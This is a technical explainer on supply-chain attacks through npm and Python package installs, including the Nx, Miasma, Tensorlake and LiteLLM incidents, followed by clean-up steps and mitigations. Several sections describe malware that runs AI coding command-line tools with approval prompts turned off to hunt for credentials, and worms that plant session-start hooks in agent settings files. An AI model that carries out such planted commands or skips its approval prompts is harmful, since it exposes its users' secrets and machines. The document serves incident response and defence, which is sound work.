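npm 12 would have blocked Cline 2.3.0's install hook in nearly every case. It would have unpacked the package, skipped the hook and printed a warning. Cline would have worked normally, since its program file was unchanged and didn't need the hook. The hook would have run only if the user had approved Cline's scripts for global installs, and few people would have done so for a package that had never needed approval.

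Packages that need their hooks are more exposed if the user has saved a permanent approval for global installs. The entries in npm's example have no version numbers, so an old approval would also cover a hijacked package's new hook. OpenClaw's documentation tells npm 12 users to add `--allow-scripts openclaw` to the install command, which applies the approval only once and is safer than saving it.

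If someone had approved Cline's hook, npm 12 would have let the second install go ahead, because `npm install -g openclaw@latest` is an ordinary command. It would only have skipped OpenClaw's own hooks and any changes they make to the shell profile. The attacker could also have avoided npm 12's block on unapproved hooks as the author of indexed-btree did, by putting the command in the program itself, which for Cline is `dist/cli.mjs`.

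Users of pnpm 10 already had this protection in February, including for global installs. A one-day waiting period would have worked too, since Cline released its fix after eight hours.

### claw_messenger: the same method with a system service

Three months later, the package claw_messenger used the same method with more serious results. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4526* (2026), which lists eighteen affected versions, the package's `postinstall` script starts two hidden processes. One installs opencode-ai, another coding agent, from a mirror of the npm registry instead of the user's configured registry. The other installs a package called claw-subagent-service and registers it as a system service with administrator rights, so it starts with the machine.

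Here `package.json` shows much less than Cline's did, because the commands are in a separate file, `dist/postinstall.js`. The two processes are also detached from npm and can keep running after the install finishes. An agent that runs `npm ls -g` immediately afterwards might see neither package, so this check needs repeating a few minutes later.

`npm uninstall claw_messenger` would leave both global packages and the service in place. Undoing the install means removing the service first, then each of the two packages by name. Even that may not be enough, since code with administrator rights could have changed anything on the machine, so reinstalling the operating system is safer.

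## Nx, Miasma and Tensorlake: installs that write to start-up files and tool settings

OpenClaw stayed idle on victims' machines because nobody had configured it. The installs in this section left commands that need no setup. The attackers put them in files that a shell, an editor or a coding agent reads when it starts, so the commands can run weeks after the install and sometimes in every project on the machine.

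### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects that had about 4.6 million npm downloads a week at the time. On 26 August 2025, at 10:32 p.m. UTC, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release nx 21.5.0 with a `postinstall` script that ran `telemetry.js`. Seven more versions followed in about two hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) traces the theft to a pull request whose title contained shell commands, which one of Nx's GitHub workflows executed.

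npm removed the bad versions of `nx` after about four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives just over five, because he counts until the maintainers revoked the compromised account. Two smaller packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, stayed up for nearly twelve, according to a copy of the advisory at CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer-security response centre.

The script did nothing on Windows. On Linux and macOS it collected environment variables, the contents of `~/.npmrc` (where npm keeps access tokens) and, if the user had logged in to the GitHub command-line tool `gh`, their GitHub token. It looked for three AI command-line tools, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started any it found with approval prompts switched off. It told them to search the disk for files such as cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and to list the paths in a text file. The script then read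 those files and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

| Place | What the install left | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc` | A final line that shuts the machine down | Deleting the line from both files |
| `/tmp/inventory.txt` | The paths that the AI tools found | Deleting the file |
| `/tmp/inventory.txt.bak` | In some versions, a backup of an earlier list | Deleting the file |
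| The victim's GitHub account | A public repository, `s1ngularity-repository` (sometimes with a number), containing `results.b64` | Deleting the repository, then replacing the stolen credentials |
| `~/.npm` | The malicious archive, and an unpacked copy if npx fetched it | `npm cache clean --force`, then deleting `~/.npm/_npx` |

Everything in the table is outside `node_modules`, so deleting that folder removes `telemetry.js`, which has already run, but leaves the listed changes in place. The cache needs clearing because npm can reinstall a locked version from it after the registry has deleted that version, and an old version of npm would then run the script again.

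*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that every new terminal shuts the machine down immediately if `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator, runs without a password. On other machines, the user gets an unexplained password prompt, and the machine shuts down if they enter the password. The shutdown line is easiest to delete in a graphical editor, without opening a terminal. Someone who only uses zsh should still check for `~/.bashrc`, because the script created `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc` if they were missing.

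The attacker's upload, `results.b64`, is the best record of what happened. Gooding and colleagues found that it includes the stolen files, the environment variables and a list of the shell profiles the script changed. Saving a private copy before deleting the repository helps identify which credentials to replace.

Nobody knows how many machines ran the script. Using public data hosted by the database company ClickHouse, Gooding and colleagues report more than 1,000 GitHub accounts with one of the attacker's repositories. This figure counts accounts rather than machines, and it leaves out victims without a GitHub token, because the script had nowhere to upload their data. Kurmi mentions thousands of repositories. From 28 August, however, attackers also used stolen tokens to make private repositories public and rename them in the same style, so a later search by name returns both kinds.

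### How a version check installed Nx

Some victims had never typed an install command. They used Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code, which checked for the newest version of Nx whenever it started. Versions 18.63 to 18.65 did this with the following command:

`npx -y nx@latest --version`

npx installs a package even if it only has to print a version number, and on the evening of 26 August the newest version was the malicious one. The `-y` option skips npx's confirmation question. Since npx ignores lockfiles, a project that had pinned a safe version of Nx gave no protection. npm 12 would have skipped the hook by default. The maintainers removed the problem in Nx Console 18.66.0.

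Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* (2025) advises users to search npm's log folder, `~/.npm/_logs`, for traces of this command and the `postinstall` script it triggered. npm keeps few logs, so a victim would have had to look soon afterwards.

In May 2026 attackers hijacked the Nx Console extension. Hsu's *Postmortem* traces this to one contributor whose routine `pnpm install` had fetched a malicious package from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, seven days earlier. The attackers used the contributor's GitHub credentials to publish Nx Console 18.95.0, which was available for 39 minutes. A GitHub employee installed it, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). The two extension stores counted 28 and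 41 downloads, but the maintainers estimated from their own analytics that thousands of users were affected. Their estimate is more plausible because editors update extensions automatically.

### Miasma, June 2026

Miasma is a variant of Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (self-copying programs) that spread through npm. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* infers that it steals a GitHub token from an infected machine and adds its files to every repository the token can change. In one case, it reached five repositories in 49 seconds.

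SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of these commits, which added six files to a table component called mantine-datatable. One file, `.github/setup.js`, is a 4.3 MB program that steals credentials, and the other five start it. Two more kinds of launcher appeared in other repositories, bringing the total to seven. The table shows where each tool keeps such commands and when it can run them.

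| Tool | File in the project | Event that can run the command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | `.claude/settings.json` | Starting a session in the folder |
| Gemini CLI (agent) | `.gemini/settings.json` | Starting a session in the folder |
| Cursor (editor with an agent) | Files in `.cursor` | Opening the folder or starting an agent session |
| VS Code (editor) | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the folder |
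| npm | `package.json` | Installing dependencies or running tests |
| Composer (PHP) | `composer.json` | Installing dependencies |
| Bundler (Ruby) | `Gemfile` | Installing dependencies |

Most of the agents and editors first show a prompt for the user to confirm that they trust the folder, but it appears only once, and many people click yes without reading it. An agent's user has usually answered it long before an attacker adds the file through a colleague's stolen account.

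The commit looked like routine maintenance because it carried the name of GitHub's automation account and had a message about updating dependencies. The message ended in `[skip ci]`, which tells GitHub not to run the project's automatic checks. GitHub's code search doesn't index files above about 384 KB, so a search finds the small launchers but not the program. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories in one analysis and, in the other, 123 that contained both the Claude and the Gemini file.

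### Commands that run with no install under way

An install hook runs once, but a line in a start-up file runs every time the tool starts. In *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions*, SafeDep describes five packages that used Claude Code's session-start hook, a shell command that the agent's harness runs at the beginning of each session. A developer who installed one and kept working in the same folder would have restarted the malware with each new session. The harness runs the command directly, so the model can't block it.

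The file determines where such a line runs and for whom. The Nx line in `~/.zshrc` ran in every new terminal. A hook in a project's `.claude/settings.json` runs only in that project, but for everyone who clones the repository. A hook in Claude Code's personal settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, runs in all of the user's projects. Uninstalling the package changes none of these files, and npm 12's approval list doesn't cover the commands in them because npm doesn't run those commands.

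*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes the same method in a worm that spread in August 2026 through keyv, a caching library that many other packages depend on. The attackers had planted start-up commands for Claude Code and VS Code in keyv's source repository, so anyone who cloned the repository and opened it could be infected without installing anything. Marinho points out that this includes a security engineer investigating the incident, or a coding agent sent to look at the code.

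Ordinary installers also edit shell profiles, and many teams commit hooks on purpose, so a single line in a settings file is not proof of an attack. It is more useful to check which program the line starts. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, looked at planted files with the same payload and found that the Claude settings pointed into the `.vscode` folder and the VS Code settings into `.claude`. The label was "Environment Setup". Deleting only one of the folders leaves part of the malware behind.

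Attacks like this will probably continue, because the tools are easy to get. Datadog Security Labs examined the source code of one such worm, published under the name of the group TeamPCP, and found that it already included persistence through AI agents.

### Tensorlake and the wipe claim

Tensorlake sells sandboxes, isolated environments in which companies run AI agents and the code those agents write. On 8 October 2026, version 0.5.144 of its npm package contained a `preinstall` hook that started a credential-stealing worm. The theft happened on the developer's own machine or build server, where people install the package, rather than inside Tensorlake's sandboxes. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, and researchers caught the release about 11 minutes after publication, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon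 de Reya.

The worm stole npm, GitHub and cloud credentials, as well as the settings files of several AI coding tools. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that it also wrote `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json` into the repositories it could reach. The attacker added the malicious files to Tensorlake's source repository, and the project's normal release workflow published them. Checking for a missing provenance attestation would have exposed the Cline and Nx releases, but it doesn't help against this kind of attack. The infected keyv release had a valid attestation because the legitimate workflow built code that was already malicious.

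Mishcon de Reya also writes that revoking a stolen GitHub token could trigger code designed to wipe the victim's home directory. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) confirms the malicious version and the theft of credentials. First-hand research by Socket and StepSecurity, as summarised by The Hacker News, confirms the trigger but not the wipe. A monitor repeatedly checks with GitHub whether the stolen token still works. When it doesn't, the monitor runs a command supplied by the attacker, which The Hacker News calls only "likely" destructive.

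Marinho found the same design in the keyv worm, whose payload files have the same names as Tensorlake's. He says public analysis can't establish what the command does because the attacker can change it remotely, so it might delete files, reinfect the machine or do nothing. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, describes the company's response to a worm of this family in May 2026, in which the command deleted the whole home directory. It is safest to assume that the Tensorlake command could do the same.

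### The order of clean-up

Normally the first step after a theft is to revoke the stolen credentials. With this monitor on the machine, doing so could destroy the developer's files, along with the evidence. Marinho therefore recommends a different order:

1. **Disconnect the machine from the network and leave it switched on.** The monitor asks GitHub about the token every 60 seconds and acts only on an error reply. Without a network it gets no reply at all, and the machine's memory may still hold evidence.
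2. **Copy the evidence.** In the keyv case the monitor kept its files in `~/.config/gh-token-monitor/`. The file `handler` holds the attacker's command, which nobody should run, and `started_at` shows when the monitor began.
3. **Remove what runs later.** This means stopping the monitor and deleting its service, a LaunchAgent on macOS or a systemd user service on Linux. On Linux the service is called "GitHub Token Validity Monitor", so it is easily mistaken for a developer tool. The planted files in `.claude` and `.vscode` and the package caches also have to go.
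4. **Revoke and replace the credentials.** The npm token comes first, because the worm uses it to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. It is best to do this from another machine.
5. **Check what the attacker did with them.** New repositories, unexpected package releases and cloud logs are the places to look.

Unplugging the cable or turning off Wi-Fi is safer than blocking GitHub with a company proxy, because the proxy might return its own error to the monitor and trigger it.

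This order leaves the stolen tokens working while someone cleans the machine. If no other machine is infected, it should be safe to revoke them from another computer once the infected one is offline, provided it stays offline until the monitor is removed. But a developer who uses the same token on a laptop and a build server may have a monitor on both, and revoking the token while only one is offline could set off the other. A team that can't rule this out should check all its machines for the monitor before revoking any tokens.

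The monitor deletes itself after 24 hours, so its absence doesn't prove a machine is clean. Marinho's paths apply to macOS and Linux, but the Tensorlake monitor uses PowerShell, a shell normally found on Windows, so Windows machines need checking too.

The Nx malware had no such monitor, and Strumpflohner's instructions reasonably begin with securing the GitHub account. Speed mattered because the attackers were already using stolen tokens two days later. Taking the machine offline first works in both cases and takes only a few seconds. Nx victims also had to revoke the GitHub CLI's access in GitHub's settings, which is the only way to cancel the CLI's tokens, according to Gooding and colleagues.

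Replacing most of the credentials is not enough. Help Net Security reports that Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, quickly replaced many tokens after the TanStack attack in May 2026 but missed one, which the attackers used to copy the company's source code. Even replacing every credential can fail if the attacker has already changed the victim's cloud accounts. The campaign described in Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) altered permissions in Amazon's cloud service and added new ways to sign in to Microsoft's. Both changes still work after the victim has replaced every credential, so someone has to find and remove them in each account.

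Marinho advises rebuilding from scratch all build servers and any other machine known to have run the malware. OSV (2026) similarly warns, in its entry for a package with the same payload, that removing the package may not remove everything it installed. Rebuilding a developer's laptop is a nuisance, but deleting only the known files may miss others, because the lists come from researchers' analysis of particular versions and the attacker can send a machine different code at any time.

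### Which records show the changes

The best record of changes to shell profiles is one the user sets up beforehand. Some developers keep their dotfiles (settings files in the home folder whose names begin with a dot) in a Git repository and replace the originals with links to the copies there. Running `git diff` in that repository would have shown the Nx shutdown line. The same works for `~/.claude/settings.json`, although that file may contain secrets that shouldn't go to GitHub. Without such a repository, the user can compare these files with backups.

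In a project, the normal Git history is more useful than it was for `node_modules`, because the planted files have to be in the repository to reach other people. This command lists the commits that touched the relevant folders, on every branch that the machine has a copy of:

`git log --all -- .claude .gemini .cursor .vscode .github`

A commit's author name is weak evidence of who made it. Miasma used GitHub's automation account, and the worm that WorkOS examined signed its commits as `claude`. A developer who uses Claude Code might mistake those commits for their own agent's work. If the project ignores `.vscode`, as many do, `git status` shows a new file that an install wrote there only with the `--ignored` flag.

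npm's logs can show that a hook ran, but they don't list the files it wrote. Security scanners differ in what they can detect. A scanner that compares lockfiles with a list of bad versions would miss the Nx Console victims and anyone who had only opened a cloned folder. Monitoring software that was already running during the install gives much more detail. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran a malicious version of Nx on a monitored build server, and the log shows npm starting `telemetry.js`, which then called `gh auth token` to get the GitHub token. Few developers run anything like this on their laptops. Marinho has published a free scanner that checks lockfiles and also looks for the token monitor.

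Attackers can also delete records on GitHub. Help Net Security describes a November 2026 campaign in which the attacker reversed each change within a minute and then deleted the workflow run and its logs. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of runs.

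## Python build backends, setup.py and .pth files

pip has no equivalent of npm's `postinstall`, but a Python package can still run its own code on the user's machine. A source distribution can do so while pip builds it. A wheel, which pip only unpacks, may contain a `.pth` file, which Python reads every time it starts. In March 2026 an attacker used a `.pth` file to steal credentials from users of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models.

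### How pip builds a source distribution

For a given version of a package, pip installs a wheel if one fits the computer and the Python version, and otherwise builds from source. Source builds happen regularly with psycopg2, a library for connecting to PostgreSQL databases, because its maintainers have long published it for Linux only as source.

pip leaves the building to a separate program, the build backend, which the package names in its `pyproject.toml`. This example extends one in pip's *Build System Interface*:

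```toml
[build-system]
requires = ["setuptools ~= 58.0", "cython ~= 0.29.0"]
build-backend = "setuptools.build_meta"
```

After reading this file, pip works through the following steps:

1. It creates a temporary directory and adds it to `sys.path`, the list of folders in which Python looks for code to import. pip calls this an isolated environment.
2. It installs the build requirements there, in this case setuptools and Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C. If a requirement exists only as a source distribution, pip has to build that first.
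3. It calls the backend's function `get_requires_for_build_wheel`, if there is one, and installs any further requirements that the function returns.
4. It calls `prepare_metadata_for_build_wheel` to get the package's name, version and dependencies. If the backend lacks this function, pip builds the wheel straight away and reads the details from it.
5. It calls `build_wheel`, which may compile C code.
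6. It unpacks the finished wheel and usually keeps a copy in its cache, which on Linux is under `~/.cache/pip`.

PEP 517, a Python packaging standard, defines these functions, which are ordinary Python code that pip calls before it installs the package. pip needs a package's dependencies to choose compatible versions, so it may run the backend for a version that it then rejects. `pip download` and `pip install --dry-run` can also run the backend, although neither installs anything.

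Build isolation only separates packages from each other, so a project can build with an old version of setuptools without replacing the user's newer one. It doesn't limit file or network access, so the backend can read SSH keys, add a line to `~/.zshrc` and contact any server, just as an npm hook can. pip deletes the temporary directory afterwards, but not anything the build wrote elsewhere.

Building psycopg2 is harmless in itself, but it often leads to further changes. The build looks for `pg_config`, a program that comes with PostgreSQL's development files, and fails if the program is missing. An agent will then often install those files with the operating system's package manager, so installing one Python dependency also changes `/usr`. Installing `psycopg2-binary`, the same library as a ready-made wheel, avoids both the build and the system packages.

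### setup.py and editable installs

Older packages have a `setup.py` instead of a `[build-system]` table. The package's author writes this Python program, and setuptools runs it during the build. It normally just describes the package, but it can contain any other code.

pip used to run `setup.py install` directly in some cases, and the script then put its own files into the environment. pip 23.1 removed that route, and pip 25.3 removed the last similar ones. Every file that pip installs now passes through a wheel, which makes the list of installed files more reliable. `setup.py` still runs, however, and its other effects don't appear in that list.

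Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, built a detector for malicious packages and used it to find 683 malicious package versions on PyPI in eight months. They consider install-time code the attacker's best chance, because the victim only has to install the package. They also write that pip runs `setup.py` during installation, but pip does this only for source distributions.

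A package without a `setup.py` isn't necessarily safer. Backends such as Hatchling can work from settings alone, but `pyproject.toml` may also name a backend inside the package's own source code. Build requirements can also be web or Git addresses. An example in pip's documentation fetches setuptools from the main branch of its GitHub repository, so the code could change from one day to the next.

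Agents also often run `pip install -e .`, which makes an editable install of the project they are working on. The backend produces a wheel that links to the source folder instead of copying it, according to the developer chipx86's notes on Python packaging. The link is usually a `.pth` file containing the folder's path, so changes to the source take effect without another install. The `.pth` file is in the Python environment, which Git normally ignores. If someone deletes the source folder, the leftover link is harmless because Python skips paths that don't exist.

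### How a wheel can run code later

A wheel is a zip archive. pip copies its files into the `site-packages` folder, creates small launcher scripts for any commands, and compiles the Python files to bytecode, which loads faster. None of this runs the package's code, and the wheel format has no post-install step. The code normally runs when a program imports the package or someone runs one of its commands.

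`.pth` files are the main exception. According to Python's *site* documentation, Python looks for them in `site-packages` at every start and reads them in alphabetical order. Most lines in a `.pth` file are folders to add to `sys.path`. Python executes any line that begins with `import`, as in the second line here:

```
/home/ana/reports/src
import os; os.environ.setdefault("REPORTS_MODE", "dev")
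```

Code in a `.pth` file has to fit on one line, but that line can decode and run a program of any length. It runs even if no one uses the package that supplied it. A `.pth` file in a project's virtual environment affects only that environment's Python, while one in the system's Python affects every program that uses that Python.

Some legitimate packages rely on `import` lines in `.pth` files. setuptools installs `distutils-precedence.pth`, which makes Python use setuptools' version of an older build library. Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests run, uses a `.pth` file to start measuring in every new Python process. Its maintainer explained this in the forum thread on *PEP 829*, a proposal to limit such code. An `import` line is a reason to read the file but doesn't prove an attack.

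### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives programs one interface to the language models of many companies. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published version 1.82.7 on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says both were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, blocking new installs. The maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build pipeline that attackers had compromised earlier. The attacker used stolen credentials to upload the packages straight to PyPI and did not change the GitHub repository, so an agent that read the source code there before installing would have found nothing wrong.

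The two versions ran their malicious code at different times. In 1.82.7 it was in `proxy_server.py`, part of the server that passes requests on to language models. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, writes that the code ran only if the package was imported. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says the trigger was importing `litellm.proxy` specifically. A script that only called a model through LiteLLM should therefore not have triggered the code.

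Version 1.82.8 had the same code and also a `.pth` file, `litellm_init.pth`, as LiteLLM confirms. The file was 34,628 bytes long, according to a GitHub report quoted in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026). It ran whenever Python started in the affected environment. Snyk's examples of processes that would trigger it include pip and the language server, a background program that gives an editor its code suggestions. Willison says that installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, though strictly the file ran only when the next Python process started. For an agent, that is usually the next test run, seconds later.

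The code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security research, reports that the code also installed a systemd service (a background service on Linux) that repeatedly checked the attacker's server for programs to run, and that on Kubernetes it created privileged containers on every machine in the cluster. LiteLLM's own page mentions neither, but *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) also says the malware installed a backdoor, so it is best to check for both.

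| Place | What may be there | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| `site-packages` | The LiteLLM package and, with 1.82.8, `litellm_init.pth` | Deleting the virtual environment and creating a new one |
| systemd services | A service that downloads and runs programs | Stopping the service, then deleting its definition and program |
| Kubernetes cluster | Privileged containers on every machine | Deleting them and rebuilding the machines |
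| pip or uv cache | The malicious wheel | `pip cache purge` or `uv cache clean litellm` |
| Off the machine | Stolen credentials | Replacing every credential the code could have read |

### Checking for LiteLLM without starting Python

LiteLLM tells users to check their version with `pip show litellm`. With 1.82.8 this is risky, because pip is a Python program and starting it would run the malicious file again. It is safer to search with a tool that doesn't use Python:

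```
find ~ /usr /opt \( -name litellm_init.pth \
  -o -name 'litellm-1.82.[78].dist-info' \) 2>/dev/null
```

The second pattern matches the folder where pip keeps its records of an installed package. It is needed to find version 1.82.7, which had no `.pth` file. LiteLLM's own `find` command searches only the system folder for Python 3.13, so it would miss virtual environments, where agents usually install packages.

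An empty result doesn't prove that the machine is clean. Upgrading LiteLLM or deleting the project removes both traces but would leave a systemd service in place. pip prints a line such as `Successfully installed litellm-1.82.8` after an install, so the agent's transcript and build server logs are also worth searching.

LiteLLM publishes two user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the bad versions. By default they check the current day from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, so anyone using them has to set the date. Extending the end time to 16:00 is also sensible, because LiteLLM considers installs up to then at risk. LiteLLM says its team and PyPI had deleted the packages by that time.

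If the search finds a bad version, the clean-up order for the keyv worm also works here, with the added step of deleting the Python environment before replacing the credentials. LiteLLM recommends version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later version that its team has verified, such as 1.83.0. The team compared the published files of earlier releases with the source code on GitHub and found no other bad versions.

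LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependency list pins exact versions. The people most at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or didn't know they had it because an agent framework had installed it as a dependency.

### Records of a Python install

pip keeps its records in a folder next to the package, such as `litellm-1.82.8.dist-info`. The most useful one is `RECORD`, a text file with one line for each installed file, giving its path, checksum and size. The entry for the malicious file would look like this, with the checksum left out:

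`litellm_init.pth,sha256=...,34628`

Snyk points out that the file passes integrity checks because `RECORD` lists it correctly. Whoever builds a wheel also writes its `RECORD`, so a matching checksum only shows that a file hasn't changed since the build.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `RECORD` | Every file pip installed from the wheel | Anything that build code or the package itself wrote |
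| `INSTALLER` | The tool that installed the package, such as pip or uv | Who ran it, and why |
| `direct_url.json` | The web address, Git commit or local folder the package came from, and whether the install is editable | Packages from PyPI, which have no such file |
| Lockfile | Package versions and the checksums of their archives | What a build ran or changed |
| The harness's transcript | pip's messages, such as `Building wheel for psycopg2` | What the build did |

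`RECORD` can help to explain an unfamiliar `.pth` file. These commands, run inside `site-packages`, list all the `.pth` files that contain code and then the package that installed one of them:

```
grep -l '^import' *.pth
grep -l 'litellm_init.pth' *.dist-info/RECORD
```

If no `RECORD` lists the file, pip probably didn't install it from a wheel. A build script or a program that ran later may have put it there, so it is worth inspecting.

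Lockfiles usually don't cover build requirements. Python's standard format, `pylock.toml`, has no field for them, and uv, a faster alternative to pip, doesn't normally include them in its lockfile. Two people who install the same locked source distribution a month apart may build it with different versions of setuptools, and so run different code. pip can now write a lockfile with `pip lock .`, and pip 26.1 has experimental support for installing from `pylock.toml`, according to Bite Code's *What's up Python?*.

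pip hides the backend's output unless the build fails or the user adds `-v`. A successful build therefore leaves a few lines such as "Installing build dependencies" in the agent's transcript, or nothing at all if the agent used the quiet option, `-q`.

### Installing only wheels

The simplest way to stop build code is to refuse source distributions:

`pip install --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt`

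uv accepts the same option in `uv pip install`, and a project can set `no-build = true` in its uv settings. A team can also set the environment variable `PIP_ONLY_BINARY` to `:all:` in the container where the agent works. This works well for most popular packages, which publish wheels for common computers. On Linux it stops psycopg2 and uWSGI, a web server, which their maintainers have long offered there only as source. It also affects many compiled packages on unusual processors or just after a new Python release.

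With this option, if a package's newest version has no suitable wheel but an older one does, and the project hasn't pinned the version, pip installs the older one without an error. An agent might then spend a long time on a bug that the maintainers have already fixed. The option works best with exact versions.

Where a project really needs a source build, it can make an exception for one package:

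`pip install --only-binary :all: --no-binary psycopg2 -r requirements.txt`

The `--only-binary` option is pip's closest equivalent to npm 12's list of approved scripts. It is weaker because an agent can drop the option when an install fails, leaving no record in the project. A harness rule that requires user approval for any `pip install` without `--only-binary` would help.

A project that has to build from source can at least pin the versions of its build tools. pip 25.3 added `--build-constraint`, which takes a file of allowed versions, and uv has a `build-constraint-dependencies` setting. Pinning protects against a hijacked new release of setuptools or Cython, but the package's own `setup.py` still runs. pip's `--require-hashes` doesn't replace pinning, because it checks the packages in the requirements file but not the tools that pip fetches to build them. Alternatively, with `--no-build-isolation`,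 pip installs no build requirements and uses whatever the user has already installed.

None of this would have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because `litellm_init.pth` was in the wheel. It was also in the source distribution, as a link in GitLab's security advisory shows. A lockfile from before the attack would have protected a project, as long as nobody updated it that morning. Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have worked, and uv's `exclude-newer` setting and pip 26's similar `--uploaded-prior-to` option can enforce that wait. The waiting period is probably more useful for an agent that often adds dependencies, since a new dependency isn't in the old lockfile.

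Rust and Ruby have the same problem with builds. Cargo compiles and runs a package's `build.rs` before it compiles the package. RubyGems runs a file usually called `extconf.rb` when it installs a package with C code. Unlike pip, Cargo includes the packages that build scripts depend on in its lockfile. But Rust packages normally come as source, so there is no simple equivalent of installing only wheels.

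### Python 3.15 and the limits on .pth code

After the LiteLLM attack, someone asked Python's developers to remove `.pth` files. One developer, ffy00, argued that this would break a lot of existing code and do little for security. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed a narrower change, which keeps the lines that add folders to Python's import path and phases out the lines that run code. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, Python's Steering Council accepted the proposal on 24 April 2026.

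The change is part of Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026 according to Python's release notes. A package that needs code to run at start-up can now install a `.start` file, which names a function instead of containing code:

`reports.startup:initialize`

Python imports the module `reports.startup` and calls `initialize`. If a `.start` file and a `.pth` file have the same base name, Python ignores the `import` lines in the `.pth` file. This lets package authors support both old and new versions of Python.

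Python 3.15 still runs the old `import` lines in a `.pth` file when there is no matching `.start` file, and it shows a deprecation notice only when started with `-v`. According to Python's documentation, 3.18 will be the first version to ignore these lines. LiteLLM's malicious file would therefore have worked on the newest Python, and the same trick will keep working for several years on machines that don't upgrade.

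An attacker can also use a `.start` file. When the Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, it asked Warsaw to state clearly that the threat of a malicious package running code at start-up is unchanged. The code does become easier to find, because someone can list the `.start` files in `site-packages`, see which function each one calls and read it, whereas a `.pth` file might contain 34 kilobytes of encoded text. Warsaw hopes a later proposal will let administrators choose which packages may run code at start-up. That would be more useful than the new file format, because the only current switch is Python's `-S` option. It turns off all start-up files, but it normally also stops Python from finding installed packages, so few programs can run with it.

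Some legitimate packages will stop working properly on Python 3.18 unless their authors add `.start` files. This affects editable installs of projects with complicated folder layouts, for which setuptools uses an `import` line, and Coverage.py's measurement of new processes. Editable installs that only add a folder will keep working. Anyone checking an environment for start-up code on Python 3.15 to 3.17 has to look at both `.pth` and `.start` files. They should also look for `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py`, which Python tries to import at every start and which PEP 829 doesn't change.

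## Global installs, toolchain installers and shared caches

An install can break other projects even if it contains no malicious code. Compilers, command-line tools and system libraries usually go into folders that every project on the machine shares, so replacing one for a single project replaces it for all of them. Coding agents often have a reason to install these, because a missing command or library is a common cause of failed builds.

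### System Python and PEP 668

Most Linux distributions include Python and use it to run some of their own tools. Users who type `python3` normally get the same copy, so the system's tools can import any package that pip adds to it. *PEP 668* (Thomas, Klose and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Fedora, where one `pip install` could break `dnf`, the command that installs and repairs the system's software. Running `sudo pip uninstall` afterwards could make things worse by deleting packages that belonged to the operating system.

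Their proposal became a standard in June 2022. It lets a distribution put a marker file called `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` in Python's standard library folder. PyPA's *Externally Managed Environments*, the current text of the standard, says that pip and similar tools should check for this file whenever they run outside a virtual environment, and stop if they find it. The file supplies the error message, which on Debian points users to apt, a virtual environment or pipx, a tool that gives each Python application its own environment. PythonSpeed's *Externally managed environments* shows `pip install flask` failing this way in a container based on Debian 12, right after apt has installed Python and pip.

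The marker also blocks `pip install --user`, even though that option needs no administrator rights and puts packages in the home folder (on Linux, under `~/.local/lib`). *Break my System, Please!* (Brennan, 2025) describes getting the resulting error on Arch Linux when trying to install the tool virtme-ng this way. The marker blocks these installs because the system's Python also reads the user's folder. If an agent puts a new version of PyYAML there, system tools that use PyYAML will import that version instead of the distribution's when the user starts them.

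With `--break-system-packages`, pip skips the check for that one command. Where the files go depends on who runs it. An ordinary user who can't write to the system folders gets a `--user` install. For root on Debian and Fedora, pip writes to `/usr/local/lib`, while the distribution keeps its own packages in `/usr/lib`. Python searches the user's folder first, then `/usr/local/lib`, then `/usr/lib`, so the distribution's copy stays on disk but Python stops using it. This makes the change easy to reverse:

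`pip uninstall --break-system-packages pyyaml`

Python then finds the distribution's copy again. On systems such as Arch Linux, which keep both kinds of package in one folder, pip running as root can overwrite the distribution's files, and only the system's package manager can restore them.

The override is sometimes the right choice. Thomas and colleagues mention Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, whose users may want the distribution's version plus a small extension from PyPI. Debian warns in its notes on Python that pip doesn't know which library versions the system's packages need, so the user risks breaking those packages.

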